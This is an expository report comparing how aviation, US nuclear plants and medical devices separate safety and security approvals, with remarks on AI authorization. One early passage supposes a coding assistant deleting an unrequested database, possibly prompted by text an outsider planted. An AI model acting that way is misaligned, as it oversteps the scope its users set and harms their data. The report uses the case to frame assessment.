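# Separate security and functional safety approvals in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, and what they suggest for AI authorization

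## What a safety approval decides and what a security approval decides

Airliners, nuclear reactors and medical devices need official permission before anyone may use them. Regulators base that permission partly on the work of safety engineers, who assess whether a machine will work without hurting people, and partly on the work of security engineers, who assess whether somebody could deliberately make it hurt people. The two professions have their own standards, methods and vocabulary, and regulators have combined their findings in different ways. Governments that use artificial intelligence now face a similar problem. An AI system in the US government already needs a security approval before it may run on an agency's network, but the approval process does not specify where a judgment about the model's own behavior would fit.

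### The terms

Functional safety is freedom from unacceptable harm caused by a system's own faults, design errors or foreseeable misuse, rather than by an attacker. Electrical engineers use the term more narrowly. *Functional safety* (2013), an entry in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), limits it to the part of safety that depends on units "operating correctly in response to their inputs". This definition covers a relief valve that must open when pressure rises too far, but not a guard rail, which has no inputs to respond to.

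Security means protecting a system against deliberate unauthorized acts, physical or electronic. Armed guards at a reactor fence and signature checks on software updates are both security measures.

Safety and security overlap more than these definitions suggest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) states in its glossary that there is no exact distinction between the general terms "safety" and "security". It links security to intentional acts but defines safety to cover harm from radiation "whatever the cause", so a saboteur's release of radiation is a matter of both. Functional safety excludes sabotage, which makes it the more useful term for comparing approvals.

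*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026), a paper on the Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, distinguishes the two by the direction of harm. Safety concerns the harm a system does to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment does to the system. This works as a first approximation, but it is hard to apply in the cases that trouble regulators, where an attacker corrupts a system to make it injure people. The paper also lists features that can serve safety but give an intruder another way in, including remote diagnostic ports, emergency maintenance passwords and over-the-air update channels.

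A safety approval is an authority's finding that a product or plant is acceptably safe. Aviation authorities issue type certificates for aircraft designs, nuclear regulators license reactors, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears or approves medical devices. The standard is acceptable safety because no regulator demands zero risk. In an overview of its functional safety standard, the IEC (2022) defines tolerable risk as the risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values.

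A security authorization, by contrast, is a management decision to accept risk. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *security authorization to operate* as a decision by a senior official to let an information system operate and to explicitly accept the risk, based on an agreed set of controls. This person is called the *authorizing official*. Some of the federal documents behind NIST's entry for that term give "Accreditation Authority" as a synonym, because the decision used to be called accreditation. The official accepts the *residual risk*, which NIST defines as the portion of risk that remains after security measures are in place.

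A type certificate is a finding about an aircraft design, and it covers every aircraft that conforms to the design, whoever flies it. A security authorization is a decision about a particular system, made by someone who answers for the organization that will run it. That person weighs danger to individuals alongside danger to the agency's mission, assets and reputation, and can reasonably accept more risk when the agency badly needs the system for its mission.

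AI adds another term, behavioral assessment, which means testing what an AI model does, including whether it stays within its instructions and scope, rather than how well the defenses around it hold. Suppose a coding assistant deletes a database that nobody asked it to touch. This can happen even on a well-defended server. Nobody broke in and no part wore out, so the deletion looks more like a design error than a breach. But it would be a security event if an outsider had planted the text that prompted it.

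### Fault rates and adversaries

Safety engineers can often quantify risk. One of the definitions of risk in the IAEA glossary is an expected value, R = Σ pᵢCᵢ, which is the sum over all accident sequences of each sequence's probability pᵢ times a measure of its consequence Cᵢ. The IEC's overview gives an example of a hazard that would kill one person about every 10 years if nothing guarded against it. Engineers add a safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80. An accident would still kill one person, but the expected interval between accidents becomes about 800 years.

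That arithmetic suits hardware that wears out at a known rate much better than it suits software. The IEC separates random hardware failures from systematic failures, such as software errors, omissions from a specification and maintenance mistakes. The overview cites a study of 34 incidents involving control systems, published by the UK's Health and Safety Executive, in which the specification was the primary cause of 44 percent of the failures. More than 60 percent of the failures were already in the systems before they entered service. Engineers therefore rely on development assurance for software, which means confidence based on how rigorously the software was developed and verified. The rigor required depends on how much harm a failure could cause.

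Both safety and security approvals can use numbers. The deeper difference is whether the source of the failure reacts to the design. Unlike a software bug, an attacker looks for an input that will cause a failure.

*Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) frames this in terms of assumptions. Any engineering claim that a system will do its job depends on assumptions about how its surroundings will behave. For example, a bridge will stand provided that loads and winds stay within stated limits. The wind does not respond to those limits, but in security, the environment "actively seeks to invalidate the System's assumptions". An attacker can start with the conditions that the designer considered too unlikely to plan for.

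Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, describe the same difference in how safety and security engineers work. Safety engineers assume that accidents come from random and unintentional failures and that the operator means well. Security engineers assume intelligent opponents whose methods change quickly and whose possible routes of attack may be endless. Safety engineers value openness, while security engineers accept hiding information as a legitimate control. These practices can conflict directly, because a safety certification needs a transparent argument about how the system avoids harm, and that argument can show an attacker where the system is weak.

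The two methods differ most in how they treat probability. The IAEA notes that likelihoods in security are "very unlikely to be quantifiable", because they usually depend on human decisions and not on random processes. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), guidance for companies that apply to sell a device, likewise says that nobody can work out the likelihood of a cyber incident from historical data or modeling. The agency recommends that manufacturers instead rate exploitability, meaning whether and how easily someone could make use of a weakness. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2023), a webinar on an earlier edition of the guidance, FDA policy analyst Matthew Hazelett explained that these risks depend on a human actor, whom the traditional methods cannot model.

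Unlike those who reject likelihood altogether, Johnson and Kelly see a use for rough indicators of it. They agree that uncertainty has defeated attempts at a single meaningful number for risk, but they think indicators such as an attacker's opportunity and access can guide how much assurance a system needs. These indicators give only a ranking, which can't be used as a pᵢ in the IAEA's sum.

The choice of method affects whether a defect gets fixed. According to the FDA guidance, a manufacturer doing ordinary software testing may reasonably leave a defect alone because it has little effect or seldom appears. Security testers may insist on fixing the same defect because an attacker could trigger it at will, however rarely it appears in normal use. The FDA also expects that if a hired tester exploits a weakness before a device goes on sale, real attackers will become more able to exploit it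 over the device's life, even if the device never changes. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) concludes that a security argument has to withstand faster change than a safety argument.

### An illustration with 10,000 infusion pumps

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The figures below are illustrative and describe no real product.

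Suppose that a pump has a dosing fault that causes an overdose with a probability of 1 in 10 million per hour of use, and that hospitals run 10,000 such pumps all year. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

10,000 pumps × 8,760 hours = 87.6 million pump-hours

87.6 million ÷ 10 million = 8.76 faults a year

Hospitals should expect about 9 overdoses a year. If the faults are independent, the overdoses will be scattered across wards and months, and the chance that any two happen within the same hour in a given year is only about 0.4 percent. After each overdose, staff can treat one patient and replace one pump.

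Now suppose that all 10,000 pumps share one maintenance password and accept dosing commands over a network from anyone who has it. An attacker who learns the password and can reach the pumps could order the same overdose on all of them within a minute. There would be no working pumps in reserve and far too few nurses to respond.

An analyst cannot calculate the risk of attack from the fault rate alone. She would need q, the probability that somebody succeeds in such an attack this year. The expected number of overdoses from attack is then q × 10,000, which would equal the 8.76 from faults if q were about 1 in 1,140. No amount of pump testing would show whether the true q is above or below that figure. That probability depends on who wants to do harm, whether the password has leaked and which networks reach the pumps, none of which entered the calculation of the fault rate.

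Either figure can also change without the other. If the manufacturer makes the dosing mechanism ten times more reliable, the expected number of faults drops below one a year, but the attacker can still reach 10,000 patients. Removing the network connection makes this attack impossible and leaves the expected number of faults at 8.76 a year. For real devices, the FDA says in its guidance that one with a greater software risk may have only a small cybersecurity risk because of its design, and that the reverse can also be true.

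A shared software error could also affect every pump at once without an attacker, such as a calendar bug that appears at midnight on a particular date. The figure of 8.76 therefore holds only if the faults are independent. Such an error is one of the IEC's systematic failures, and safety engineers have to look for it by means other than a failure rate. However, an attacker can wait for a night when the hospital is not ready, while the calendar bug appears on its date regardless.

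The FDA recommends that manufacturers address simultaneous compromise in a separate "multi-patient harm view", which describes how a system would resist or respond to an attack on many patients. The FDA's example is a set of bedside monitors that all restart together, leaving staff unable to watch every patient.

### Where the two findings meet

All this is a good reason to analyze safety and security separately, but it does not settle whether they need separate approvals. The FDA, for example, considers cybersecurity part of device safety but still recommends separate safety and security risk assessments for each device. The industries differ mainly in what happens after specialists finish their analyses.

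| Field | Who approves safety | Who approves security | Where the two findings meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft designs | The aviation authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration | The same authority, on evidence from a separate security process | In one type certificate |
| US nuclear power plants | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, under its safety rules | The same commission, under its security rules | In the plant operator's duty to check changes for conflicts |
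| US medical devices | The FDA | The FDA, as part of its judgment on safety | In one decision on the manufacturer's application |

In all three fields, a single regulator makes both the safety and the security findings, so the approvals are less separate than the phrase "two approvals" suggests. The degree of separation also varies by field. Nuclear power keeps two bodies of rules. Aviation keeps two processes with their own standards, but both serve the same certification. Torens compares the two step by step in *Safety versus Security in Aviation, Comparing DO-178C with Security Standards*. Medical devices have the least separation, with two assessments that lead to one conclusion.

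Johnson and Kelly propose that safety and security each keep their own process and exchange risk information at fixed synchronization points. Complete separation lets conflicts surface late, when design changes cost more. A merged process tends to assume that everyone involved is competent in both subjects, and security teams are often too small to attend all the meetings. The proposal covers how engineers should work but leaves open how many officials should sign the final approval.

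Regulators and defense departments have answered that in four ways:

1. A separate security process inside one certificate. Aviation lets security specialists use their own methods, and one authority then decides whether the design is airworthy.
2. Two sets of rules with an interface duty, meaning a legal or procedural duty to check whether a safety change harms security or a security change harms safety. US nuclear plants work under this arrangement.
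3. Security as part of safety. On this view a pump that a stranger can turn against a patient is not a safe pump, and a separate security verdict would add nothing. US device law now requires security evidence in applications for internet-capable devices.
4. Two approvals by two officials. For equipment on US military networks, the official who accepts the safety risk need not be the authorizing official who lets the equipment connect.

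## The case for a separate security process inside one certificate: aircraft

Before a new airliner gets its type certificate, the manufacturer has to complete both a safety process and a security process. The safety standards came first, and much of the security standards' structure comes from them.

### From failure conditions to software levels

The main US safety rule for the systems on large airplanes is section 25.1309 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Engineers who apply it start with failure conditions, which are effects on the airplane and the people in it. For example, loss of all braking on landing is a failure condition that many combinations of broken parts could cause.

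The engineers then rank each condition by severity. A catastrophic condition would kill many people and usually destroy the airplane. A hazardous one could kill or seriously injure a few people on board. A major one would significantly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's work. The crew can easily handle a minor one.

Under the rule, a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from any single failure. A hazardous condition must be "extremely remote" and a major one "remote". Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives these limits as average probabilities per flight hour of 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹), 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) and 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵), respectively.

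The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a simple budget. Accident records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, and failures of the airplane's systems accounted for roughly a tenth of those:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

Regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an airplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and they shared the total equally:

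10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition

Sabotage was not among the causes behind the starting figure, so the budget holds nothing for it.

To meet these limits, manufacturers usually follow ARP4754A, a standard for developing aircraft systems. In *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process*, Blecken, Hintze and God describe the standard's three levels: the whole aircraft, its systems, and the software and hardware items inside each system. Engineers work down through the levels, turning broad requirements into detailed ones, and then work back up, checking each level against its requirements. A safety assessment runs alongside this work and gives each item an assurance level based on the worst failure condition the item could help to cause.

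For software, development assurance replaces a failure rate with a list of objectives. The list is in DO-178C, a standard from the US body RTCA, which its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. One objective is that the software's requirements comply with those of the system around it. Some objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the developer must do the checking.

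| Worst effect of a failure | Probability limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Of which with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | None in the rule | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | None | E | 0 | 0 |

The counts are from Torens. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study that the FAA sponsored and published, matches the table on the step from level C to level B, which adds seven objectives and 13 requirements for independence.

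The biggest increase is from level D to level C, where the standard starts to require checks of the detailed design and the source code. Level A adds only two objectives to those of level B. Testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and verify any machine code that can't be traced to the source code.

### What DO-178C takes for granted

DO-178C lists objectives with little explanation of why meeting them should make software safe. Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the missing argument as an assurance case, which is a safety case widened to cover other properties such as security. They kept to the standard's own words where they could and refused to guess at unstated reasons.

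The argument they found concludes that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Its two premises are that the software's high-level requirements faithfully refine the system requirements, and that the finished code satisfies those high-level requirements. Both premises are about correctness, and neither is about safety.

As Holloway and Graydon point out, correct software is not always safe. A program can do exactly what its specification demands and still kill people if the specification is wrong, a possibility raised by the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In aviation, safety can be inferred from correctness because a separate safety process is supposed to have put everything necessary for safety into the requirements. If programmers add requirements of their own, DO-178C requires them to send these back to the safety engineers.

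DO-178C therefore depends on outside work to assign the right software level and to get the system requirements right. The safety process assigns the level, and a program that needed 71 objectives would get only 26 if it were wrongly placed at level D. If the system requirements fail to account for a dangerous state, or even direct the airplane into one, a team that follows DO-178C will correctly implement a bad requirement. Holloway and Graydon remark that some critics of the standard seem unaware of this dependence, because the text tends to obscure it.

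Their study analyzes the structure of an argument. It does not measure how well DO-178C works, and it isn't FAA policy. But the FAA's former chief scientist for software reviewed the reconstruction in detail, and nobody who saw it at public meetings strongly doubted that it was faithful to the standard.

DO-178C already separates the people who decide what software must do from the people who check that it does it. A security team can therefore identify a threat and write a requirement to counter it, and DO-178C gives good grounds for believing that the software will meet that requirement. But if nobody writes the requirement, a team can satisfy all 71 objectives without anyone noticing the omission.

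### Why the software standard left out sabotage

DO-178C contains no guidance on cybersecurity, as Torens notes. Part of the reason is that RTCA published the first version in 1982, when the systems that flew an airplane had few connections to anything outside it. Designers could keep critical systems physically and logically separate from the rest, and Blecken and colleagues link that practice to the long absence of cybersecurity from certification rules.

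This isolation was weakening by the time work on DO-178C began in 2005, but the committee's instructions limited what it could change. According to Holloway and Graydon, the new edition had to stay compatible with the 1992 edition unless that would prevent it from addressing the current state of software development, and the result was an update rather than a rewrite.

The division of work was another reason for the software standard not to list attacks. The standard takes its requirements from elsewhere, and deciding which hazards matter was never the software team's job, whether the hazard came from a worn sensor or a saboteur.

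RTCA and EUROCAE instead wrote a separate set of security standards. The committees said they did this because airworthiness security is a discipline that needs its own expertise. They defined it as protecting an aircraft's airworthiness from intentional unauthorized electronic interaction, which includes malware and intrusion but not physical attacks or radio jamming. Other rules, such as those on reinforced cockpit doors, deal with physical attacks.

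### The security process, step by step

DO-326A, published in 2014, sets out what manufacturers have to do. DO-356A, from 2018, explains how to do it. Drawing on Torens and Blecken and colleagues, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer plans the security work for certification and defines its scope.
2. A preliminary risk assessment of the whole aircraft identifies what an attacker could bring about and how severe the effects would be.
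3. A second preliminary assessment does the same for each system.
4. Engineers design protective measures and write security requirements, including requirements for how effective each measure must be.
5. Once the systems exist, engineers repeat the assessment for each system and then for the whole aircraft, to confirm that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The goal is to keep the aircraft safe to operate even if someone interferes with it. The manufacturer must also show that the risk assessment is complete and correct.

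DO-356A supplies the methods for these steps. Analysts identify threat conditions, the security counterpart of failure conditions, and evaluate their effects. They then work out threat scenarios, the ways an attacker might cause each condition, and assess the risk.

This analysis determines a security assurance level from 0 to 3. Minor effects require level 1 and major effects level 2. Hazardous and catastrophic effects both require level 3, but a catastrophic effect also requires a second protective measure at level 2. The two measures must be independent, diverse and isolated from each other. This is similar to the safety rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and it doesn't require estimating the probability of an attack.

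DO-326A leaves more open to negotiation than DO-178C, which specifies, objective by objective, what each software level requires. At security level 3, DO-326A recommends five plans, two of them with independence, and leaves three more for the manufacturer to negotiate with the authority. At level 1, all eight are negotiable.

### Where security results re-enter the safety assessment

The security and safety processes first connect through a shared severity scale. DO-326A has no scale of its own for harm and uses the safety engineers' categories, from catastrophic to no safety effect. The processes connect again when protective measures become part of the design.

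Suppose a manufacturer adds a wireless link so mechanics at the gate can load new software into a flight-control computer. Safety engineers ask what would happen if that computer sent a wrong command to the elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down. They judge the effect catastrophic, so the software has to meet level A, and no single failure may produce the wrong command.

Security engineers ask whether someone could use the link to load altered software. This would cause the same wrong command, so they also classify the effect as catastrophic and look for two measures. One could be a digital signature check, built to level 3, that makes the computer refuse any software the manufacturer has not signed. The other could be a locked switch, built to level 2, that keeps the link disabled until a mechanic turns it on.

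Both measures then go back to the safety process. "The computer shall reject unsigned software" becomes a system requirement, and the software team verifies it under DO-178C like any other. But the signature check also adds a new way for the computer to fail. If the computer restarted in flight and the check mistakenly rejected good software, the pilots could lose the computer when they needed it. Safety engineers have to add that failure to their list and may insist that the check run only on the ground.

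Some of the evidence can serve both processes. Torens explains that DO-356A divides its assurance objectives into those specific to security and those that concern sound development in general. A manufacturer can meet the general objectives by adding to a process it already follows for safety.

### The argument for keeping the processes separate

The committees' reason for a separate security process is expertise, but two other features of the standards also support one. The first is scope. DO-178C begins once requirements have been assigned to a piece of software, while the security standards begin with the whole aircraft and its connections. Even if two programs are flawless, a maintenance laptop that can reach both can give an intruder a path between them. An engineer who verifies either program alone has no reason to look for that path. Torens concludes that security isn't purely a software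 topic and has to enter aircraft development at the highest level.

Separate standards can also change at different speeds. DO-356 grew from 80 pages in its first edition in 2014 to 370 in its 2018 replacement. RTCA made that revision without reopening DO-178C, the software standard manufacturers had been using since 2011. If security had been a chapter of DO-178C, every such revision would have raised questions about software that was already approved.

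However, a separate security process adds objectives and reading. Torens counts 54 objectives in DO-326A and 39 in DO-356A, a total of 93, compared with 71 in DO-178C at its strictest level. A software engineer who wants to understand both safety and security has nearly 500 more pages to read.

The weak point is the handover from the system level to the software level. Blecken and colleagues found no comprehensive method in model-based engineering for passing security findings about a system to the people who write its software. Systems engineers and software engineers tend to use different modeling languages, and the DO-178C life cycle has no step for receiving security information. Developers may therefore misunderstand a security finding, or never receive it, and accidentally introduce a vulnerability.

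They would keep separate, parallel processes for systems, safety and security, and specify what each must pass to the others. Their paper is an engineering proposal, though, and gives no count of how often handovers fail in real projects.

Holloway and Graydon raise a more basic doubt about whether safety assessment and software development can remain separate processes at all as software takes over more of an airplane's functions. A separate security process would face the same problem, because each new connection gives the specialists more to tell one another.

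### The law: one design at a time

In the United States, manufacturers still do this work without a general cybersecurity rule for aircraft designs. The FAA instead issues special conditions, which are rules for a particular design, when that design has a novel or unusual feature that its ordinary standards do not adequately cover. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a proposal for general rules, explains that the agency began using special conditions for cybersecurity with the Boeing 787. Every new large-airplane project since then has had them, as has every relevant design change. The agency found its existing rules, including section 25.1309, inadequate for the vulnerabilities that connected systems create.

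These special conditions have generally required three things:

- The design must isolate the airplane's systems from unauthorized access or protect them against it, whether the access comes from inside or outside the airplane.
- It must prevent inadvertent or malicious changes to the equipment, systems and networks that safe operation depends on.
- The manufacturer must establish procedures that keep the protections working in service.

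*Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes how the FAA applies them. The manufacturer proposes how it will comply and submits a risk assessment. FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture, and the manufacturer must reduce any risks to the agency's satisfaction. The manufacturer then assembles a prototype and tests that the protections work. The FAA approves the test plans, reviews the results and makes its certification decision on the whole package, without a separate official signing for security.

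If a special condition depends on action by the airline, the airline also needs a security program for the aircraft's network. The program covers areas including access control, threat assessment and recovery from incidents, and the FAA monitors it as part of its oversight of fleet safety.

Special conditions are now an awkward way to regulate connected airplanes. They made sense when such airplanes were rare, but every new airliner is now connected, and the FAA has to declare the feature novel each time and invite public comment on much the same requirements. In 2018 Congress directed the FAA to revise its regulations so that flight-control and guidance systems would be secure against unauthorized access, and the FAA published its proposal in August 2024.

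The proposed rules would cover large airplanes, engines and propellers. Manufacturers would have to identify, assess and mitigate the hazards of unauthorized electronic interaction, and write maintenance instructions that preserve the protections. The FAA says the requirements would be substantively the same as its current special conditions, so it expects savings in time and cost rather than a higher level of safety. As GAO describes the proposal, applicants would also have to analyze how likely vulnerabilities are to be exploited. Likelihood would therefore remain part of aviation security analysis, although the proposal sets no figure for it like 10⁻⁹.

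By June 2026 the FAA had not sent a final rule to the White House budget office, which reviews major regulations before agencies issue them. In July 2026 GAO still described the rule as a proposal.

Europe's regulator, EASA, also began with special conditions, for aircraft such as the Airbus A380, but it adopted a general requirement for large airplanes sooner, publishing CS 25.1319 in 2020. The requirement obliges manufacturers to identify and assess security risks from unauthorized electronic interaction, and to mitigate them as necessary. EASA accepts the European editions of DO-326A and DO-356A as a way to comply. The security requirement is in a separate paragraph from the one on system safety, but it is part of the same certification code and covers only interference that could affect safety.

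An aircraft can also become vulnerable through the organizations that design, maintain and operate it. Torens reports that EASA proposed rules for these organizations in 2019, out of concern that regulators had paid too little attention to deliberate hazards. The European Union later adopted rules, known as Part-IS, that require manufacturers, airlines, repair stations, air traffic service providers and others to manage information security risks that could affect aviation safety, and to report serious incidents. The rules took effect in two stages, in October 2025 and February 2026.

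### When a security weakness is an unsafe condition

Certification happens once, but attackers can keep looking for weaknesses for as long as an aircraft flies. Aviation authorities already address defects that emerge in service through airworthiness directives, which are legally binding orders to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. Owners may not fly the aircraft unless they comply. Most directives concern problems such as cracks, wear and faulty parts.

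A 2025–26 directive on airplanes made by Bombardier, a Canadian manufacturer, treats the security weakness of exposed network ports as an unsafe condition, the legal category that also covers a cracked fitting.

This is a strong practical argument for the single certificate. The authority didn't need a security official with a separate power to withdraw permission, because its power to act on unsafe conditions was enough. But that power covers only weaknesses that affect safety. An intruder who copied passengers' payment details from the cabin network would harm them without making the airplane unsafe to fly.

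### What auditors found in July 2026

Between August 2024 and July 2026, GAO examined how the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) handle aviation cybersecurity. It drew up seven key practices for aircraft certification, which include defining a system's purpose; choosing, applying and testing security measures; deciding whether to approve the system; and monitoring it afterwards. GAO found that the FAA's current special conditions and its proposed rule both met all seven.

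That result is not fully independent. GAO built its list from NIST's risk management framework, an ASTM industry standard, and DO-326A itself. The FAA accepts security standards from ASTM and RTCA as a way to satisfy its special conditions, so a process built around those standards was likely to match a list that came partly from them. The audit is good evidence that the FAA's written process has no missing step, but much weaker evidence of how well engineers carry out the steps on a particular airplane.

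The operating record is reassuring, but it doesn't settle the matter either, because it would look the same if few capable attackers had tried. GAO knew of no successful cyberattack on avionics, the electronics that control and monitor an aircraft. The FAA's system for tracking safety problems had received three cyber-related reports, and officials attributed none of them to intentional interference.

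GAO was more critical of how responsibilities were divided between the two agencies. The FAA had set out who was responsible for what, but TSA's 2018 cybersecurity roadmap did not name the offices that would carry it out or describe the agency's cybersecurity role in overseeing airport and airline security programs. Of 11 companies and organizations that GAO consulted, three had trouble understanding TSA's role. Three others said the cybersecurity requirements TSA issued in March 2023 had caused confusion, because people in the industry had assumed that the FAA was responsible for such requirements.

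The agencies had to settle the boundary between their roles afterward. In February 2024 TSA clarified that its requirements did not cover anything that contributes to an aircraft's airworthiness, and later that year Congress gave the FAA exclusive authority over the cybersecurity of civil aircraft. GAO recommended that TSA define its roles in an updated roadmap, and the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, agreed. The single certificate had kept the aircraft under one regulator, but not the airports and airline computers around it.

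The FAA also approves systems by security authorization. The ground systems it uses to run US air traffic control need an authorization based on NIST's framework. The agency's handbook requires a security assessment before a system starts operating, a partial assessment every year, and a full assessment and new authorization every three years. As documented, this process also met all of GAO's key practices.

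In practice, only one of the eight systems GAO examined had a current assessment. Two were operating without ever having received an initial authorization. Four had missed their annual assessment, including two that were critical to air traffic and would cause severe or catastrophic harm if compromised. The eighth had missed its annual assessment and had gone without reauthorization since at least fiscal year 2022. Eight systems are too few to represent the whole agency, and they included business applications as well as air traffic systems. Still, GAO drew the sample mostly at random, so chance is an unlikely explanation for seven failures in eight.

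GAO tested the two processes differently, checking individual ground systems but not individual aircraft certifications. The FAA also judges manufacturers from outside, whereas it authorizes its own ground systems and bears the consequences if one has to stop. The comparison therefore doesn't show that certificates work and authorizations don't.

Safety and security also conflict in the ground systems. A 2024 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, which GAO cites, found that concern about air traffic and safety had kept the FAA from monitoring 62 of 85 air traffic systems for cyber threats in near real time. By GAO's 2026 audit, the FAA said that 20 of the 62 had monitoring and that it was still working on 35. It had retired one and considered the other six unsuitable for monitoring because of technical limits or plans to retire them.

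The FAA had formally accepted the risk from some gaps in the logging and review of privileged user accounts. In a March 2025 memo, it called the risk low and cited other protections. The acceptance was valid for one year, and the air traffic organization and the authorizing official were required to review it annually. The FAA gave GAO no documentation that the review had taken place on time.

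## The case for two sets of rules and a duty to reconcile them: nuclear plants

A US nuclear power plant has one operating license, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but the license is based on two sets of rules, one for reactor safety and one for security. Many of the security details are secret. The company that runs the plant, which the NRC calls the licensee, must make sure that what it does under one set of rules doesn't undermine the other. This duty is in section 73.58 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The NRC (2026) proposed in June to delete that section and put a shorter version elsewhere.

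### One license, two bodies of rules

The safety rules are in three parts of title 10. Under Part 50, a company gets a construction permit first and an operating license later, while Part 52 allows a single license for both. Every US power reactor running today has a license under one of these two parts. Part 53, which the NRC affirmed in March 2026, is a voluntary alternative for newer kinds of reactor.

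The security rules are in Part 73. They require the licensee to write a physical security plan, a training plan for guards, a contingency plan for responding to an attack and a cybersecurity plan. The licensee must follow these plans as a condition of its license.

The safety and security rules remain separate after the plant opens. Licensees change their plants constantly, and the NRC doesn't approve every change in advance. Section 50.59 lets a licensee modify the plant without permission if the change passes a set of tests, including that it causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents. Section 50.54(p) lets the licensee change a security plan if the change doesn't make the plan less effective. Section 73.58 is needed because an engineer can apply the first test correctly without considering the guards, and a security manager can apply the second without considering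 the reactor.

### Design basis accidents and the design basis threat

Safety engineers design a reactor to withstand a list of design basis accidents without endangering the public. A standard example is a complete break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water through the reactor. Engineers calculate how hot the fuel would get and how much radiation would escape, assuming a piece of safety equipment also fails.

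Security planners work from the design basis threat, the defined adversary that a plant must be able to defend against. The public rules describe this adversary in general terms, including armed attackers, help from an insider, vehicle bombs on land or water, and a cyberattack. The NRC keeps the number of attackers and the details of their weapons secret.

Backup equipment protects much less against an attacker than against an accident. Two emergency pumps will rarely fail together by chance, but an intruder with explosives who can reach both pump rooms can destroy both.

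Security planners therefore identify target sets, which are combinations of equipment and operator actions whose combined loss would lead to serious damage. Guards have to keep attackers from defeating any complete set. Identifying the sets takes detailed knowledge of how the reactor can fail, so the security program depends on safety engineers from the start.

For evidence, safety engineers rely on calculations and equipment tests, while security planners rely heavily on force-on-force exercises. In these exercises, a mock attack team tries to reach a target set and the plant's guards try to stop it. The NRC runs one at each plant at least every three years, and licensees hold their own every year.

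An exercise can show whether guards, alarms and barriers work together against one plan of attack, but it can't produce a failure rate, and guards who defeat one plan might lose to another. Still, exercises have exposed problems that paperwork missed. The NRC (2022) revised its guide on applying the design basis threat partly because inspections and exercises had shown where licensees needed clearer instructions.

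### The cybersecurity rule

The NRC (2009) added a cybersecurity rule, § 73.54, in the same revision of Part 73 that created the interface duty. Licensees must protect the digital systems associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness against cyberattacks up to and including the design basis threat. The rule is a security regulation, but much of the equipment it protects is safety equipment.

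The NRC first proposed making cybersecurity part of the physical security program, but then moved the requirements to their own section so that it could later extend them to other kinds of facilities. As a result, each plant had to submit a separate cybersecurity plan for approval, and the approved plan became part of the basis for its license.

The original security rule required "high assurance" of protection, whereas the safety rules require "reasonable assurance". In 2016 the commissioners decided that the two phrases meant the same thing in practice and that security rules shouldn't aim for zero risk. The June 2026 proposal would put "reasonable assurance" into the security rules.

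Experience with reporting also suggests that cybersecurity doesn't need to be separate in every respect. The NRC has a special rule, § 73.77, for reporting cyber events at power plants, but the agency says no licensee has ever made a report under it. Licensees have instead used the existing channels for safety events and security events. The NRC now proposes to require this, with the channel depending on which function the event affected. This makes sense when the cause of a computer fault is unclear at first, because operators will know which equipment stopped working well before anyone knows whether an attacker was responsible. The 2008 shutdown of the Hatch plant in Georgia, for instance, followed a routine software update.

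### Reasons to keep the rules apart

Secrecy is the most practical reason for having two sets of rules. Much of a plant's safety analysis is public, but the details of its defenses are Safeguards Information, which is unclassified but protected by law. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC ordered plants to strengthen security and described the results publicly only in general terms, such as more patrols, additional barriers and vehicle checks farther from the plant.

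With two sets of documents, the NRC can keep the defenses secret and leave most of the safety analysis open to critics.

Another reason for separate rules is that safety and security require different kinds of knowledge. Engineers can work out possible accidents by studying the plant, but judging who might attack it requires government intelligence. That judgment can change suddenly even when the reactor hasn't changed. Between February 2002 and April 2003, the NRC issued four security orders, including one that revised the design basis threat, without having to redo the accident analyses.

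However, separation didn't keep the security regulations themselves up to date. When the NRC proposed revising them in 2006, they hadn't been significantly revised in nearly 30 years. The agency had been able to move quickly because it could issue orders.

The reactor rules can cover attacks, not just accidents, if people other than the guards have to deal with the damage. In 2009 the NRC adopted requirements for coping with an aircraft attack and with the loss of large areas of a plant to fire or explosion. It had first proposed to put them in the security rules, but commenters objected that the work didn't belong specifically to the security organization. The NRC agreed and put them in the reactor rules, Part 50.

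Separation also has a drawback, which is greatest while engineers are still designing a plant. The NRC acknowledges that the companies that built today's reactors did not consider security in their initial designs. It says that building security in early can be significantly cheaper than adding it later. But this is hard for designers who can't see the security information. Current rules require them to process Safeguards Information on standalone computers, which the NRC says is a significant burden for companies trying to design security into new reactors. It proposes to let people view the information over a network under strict controls.

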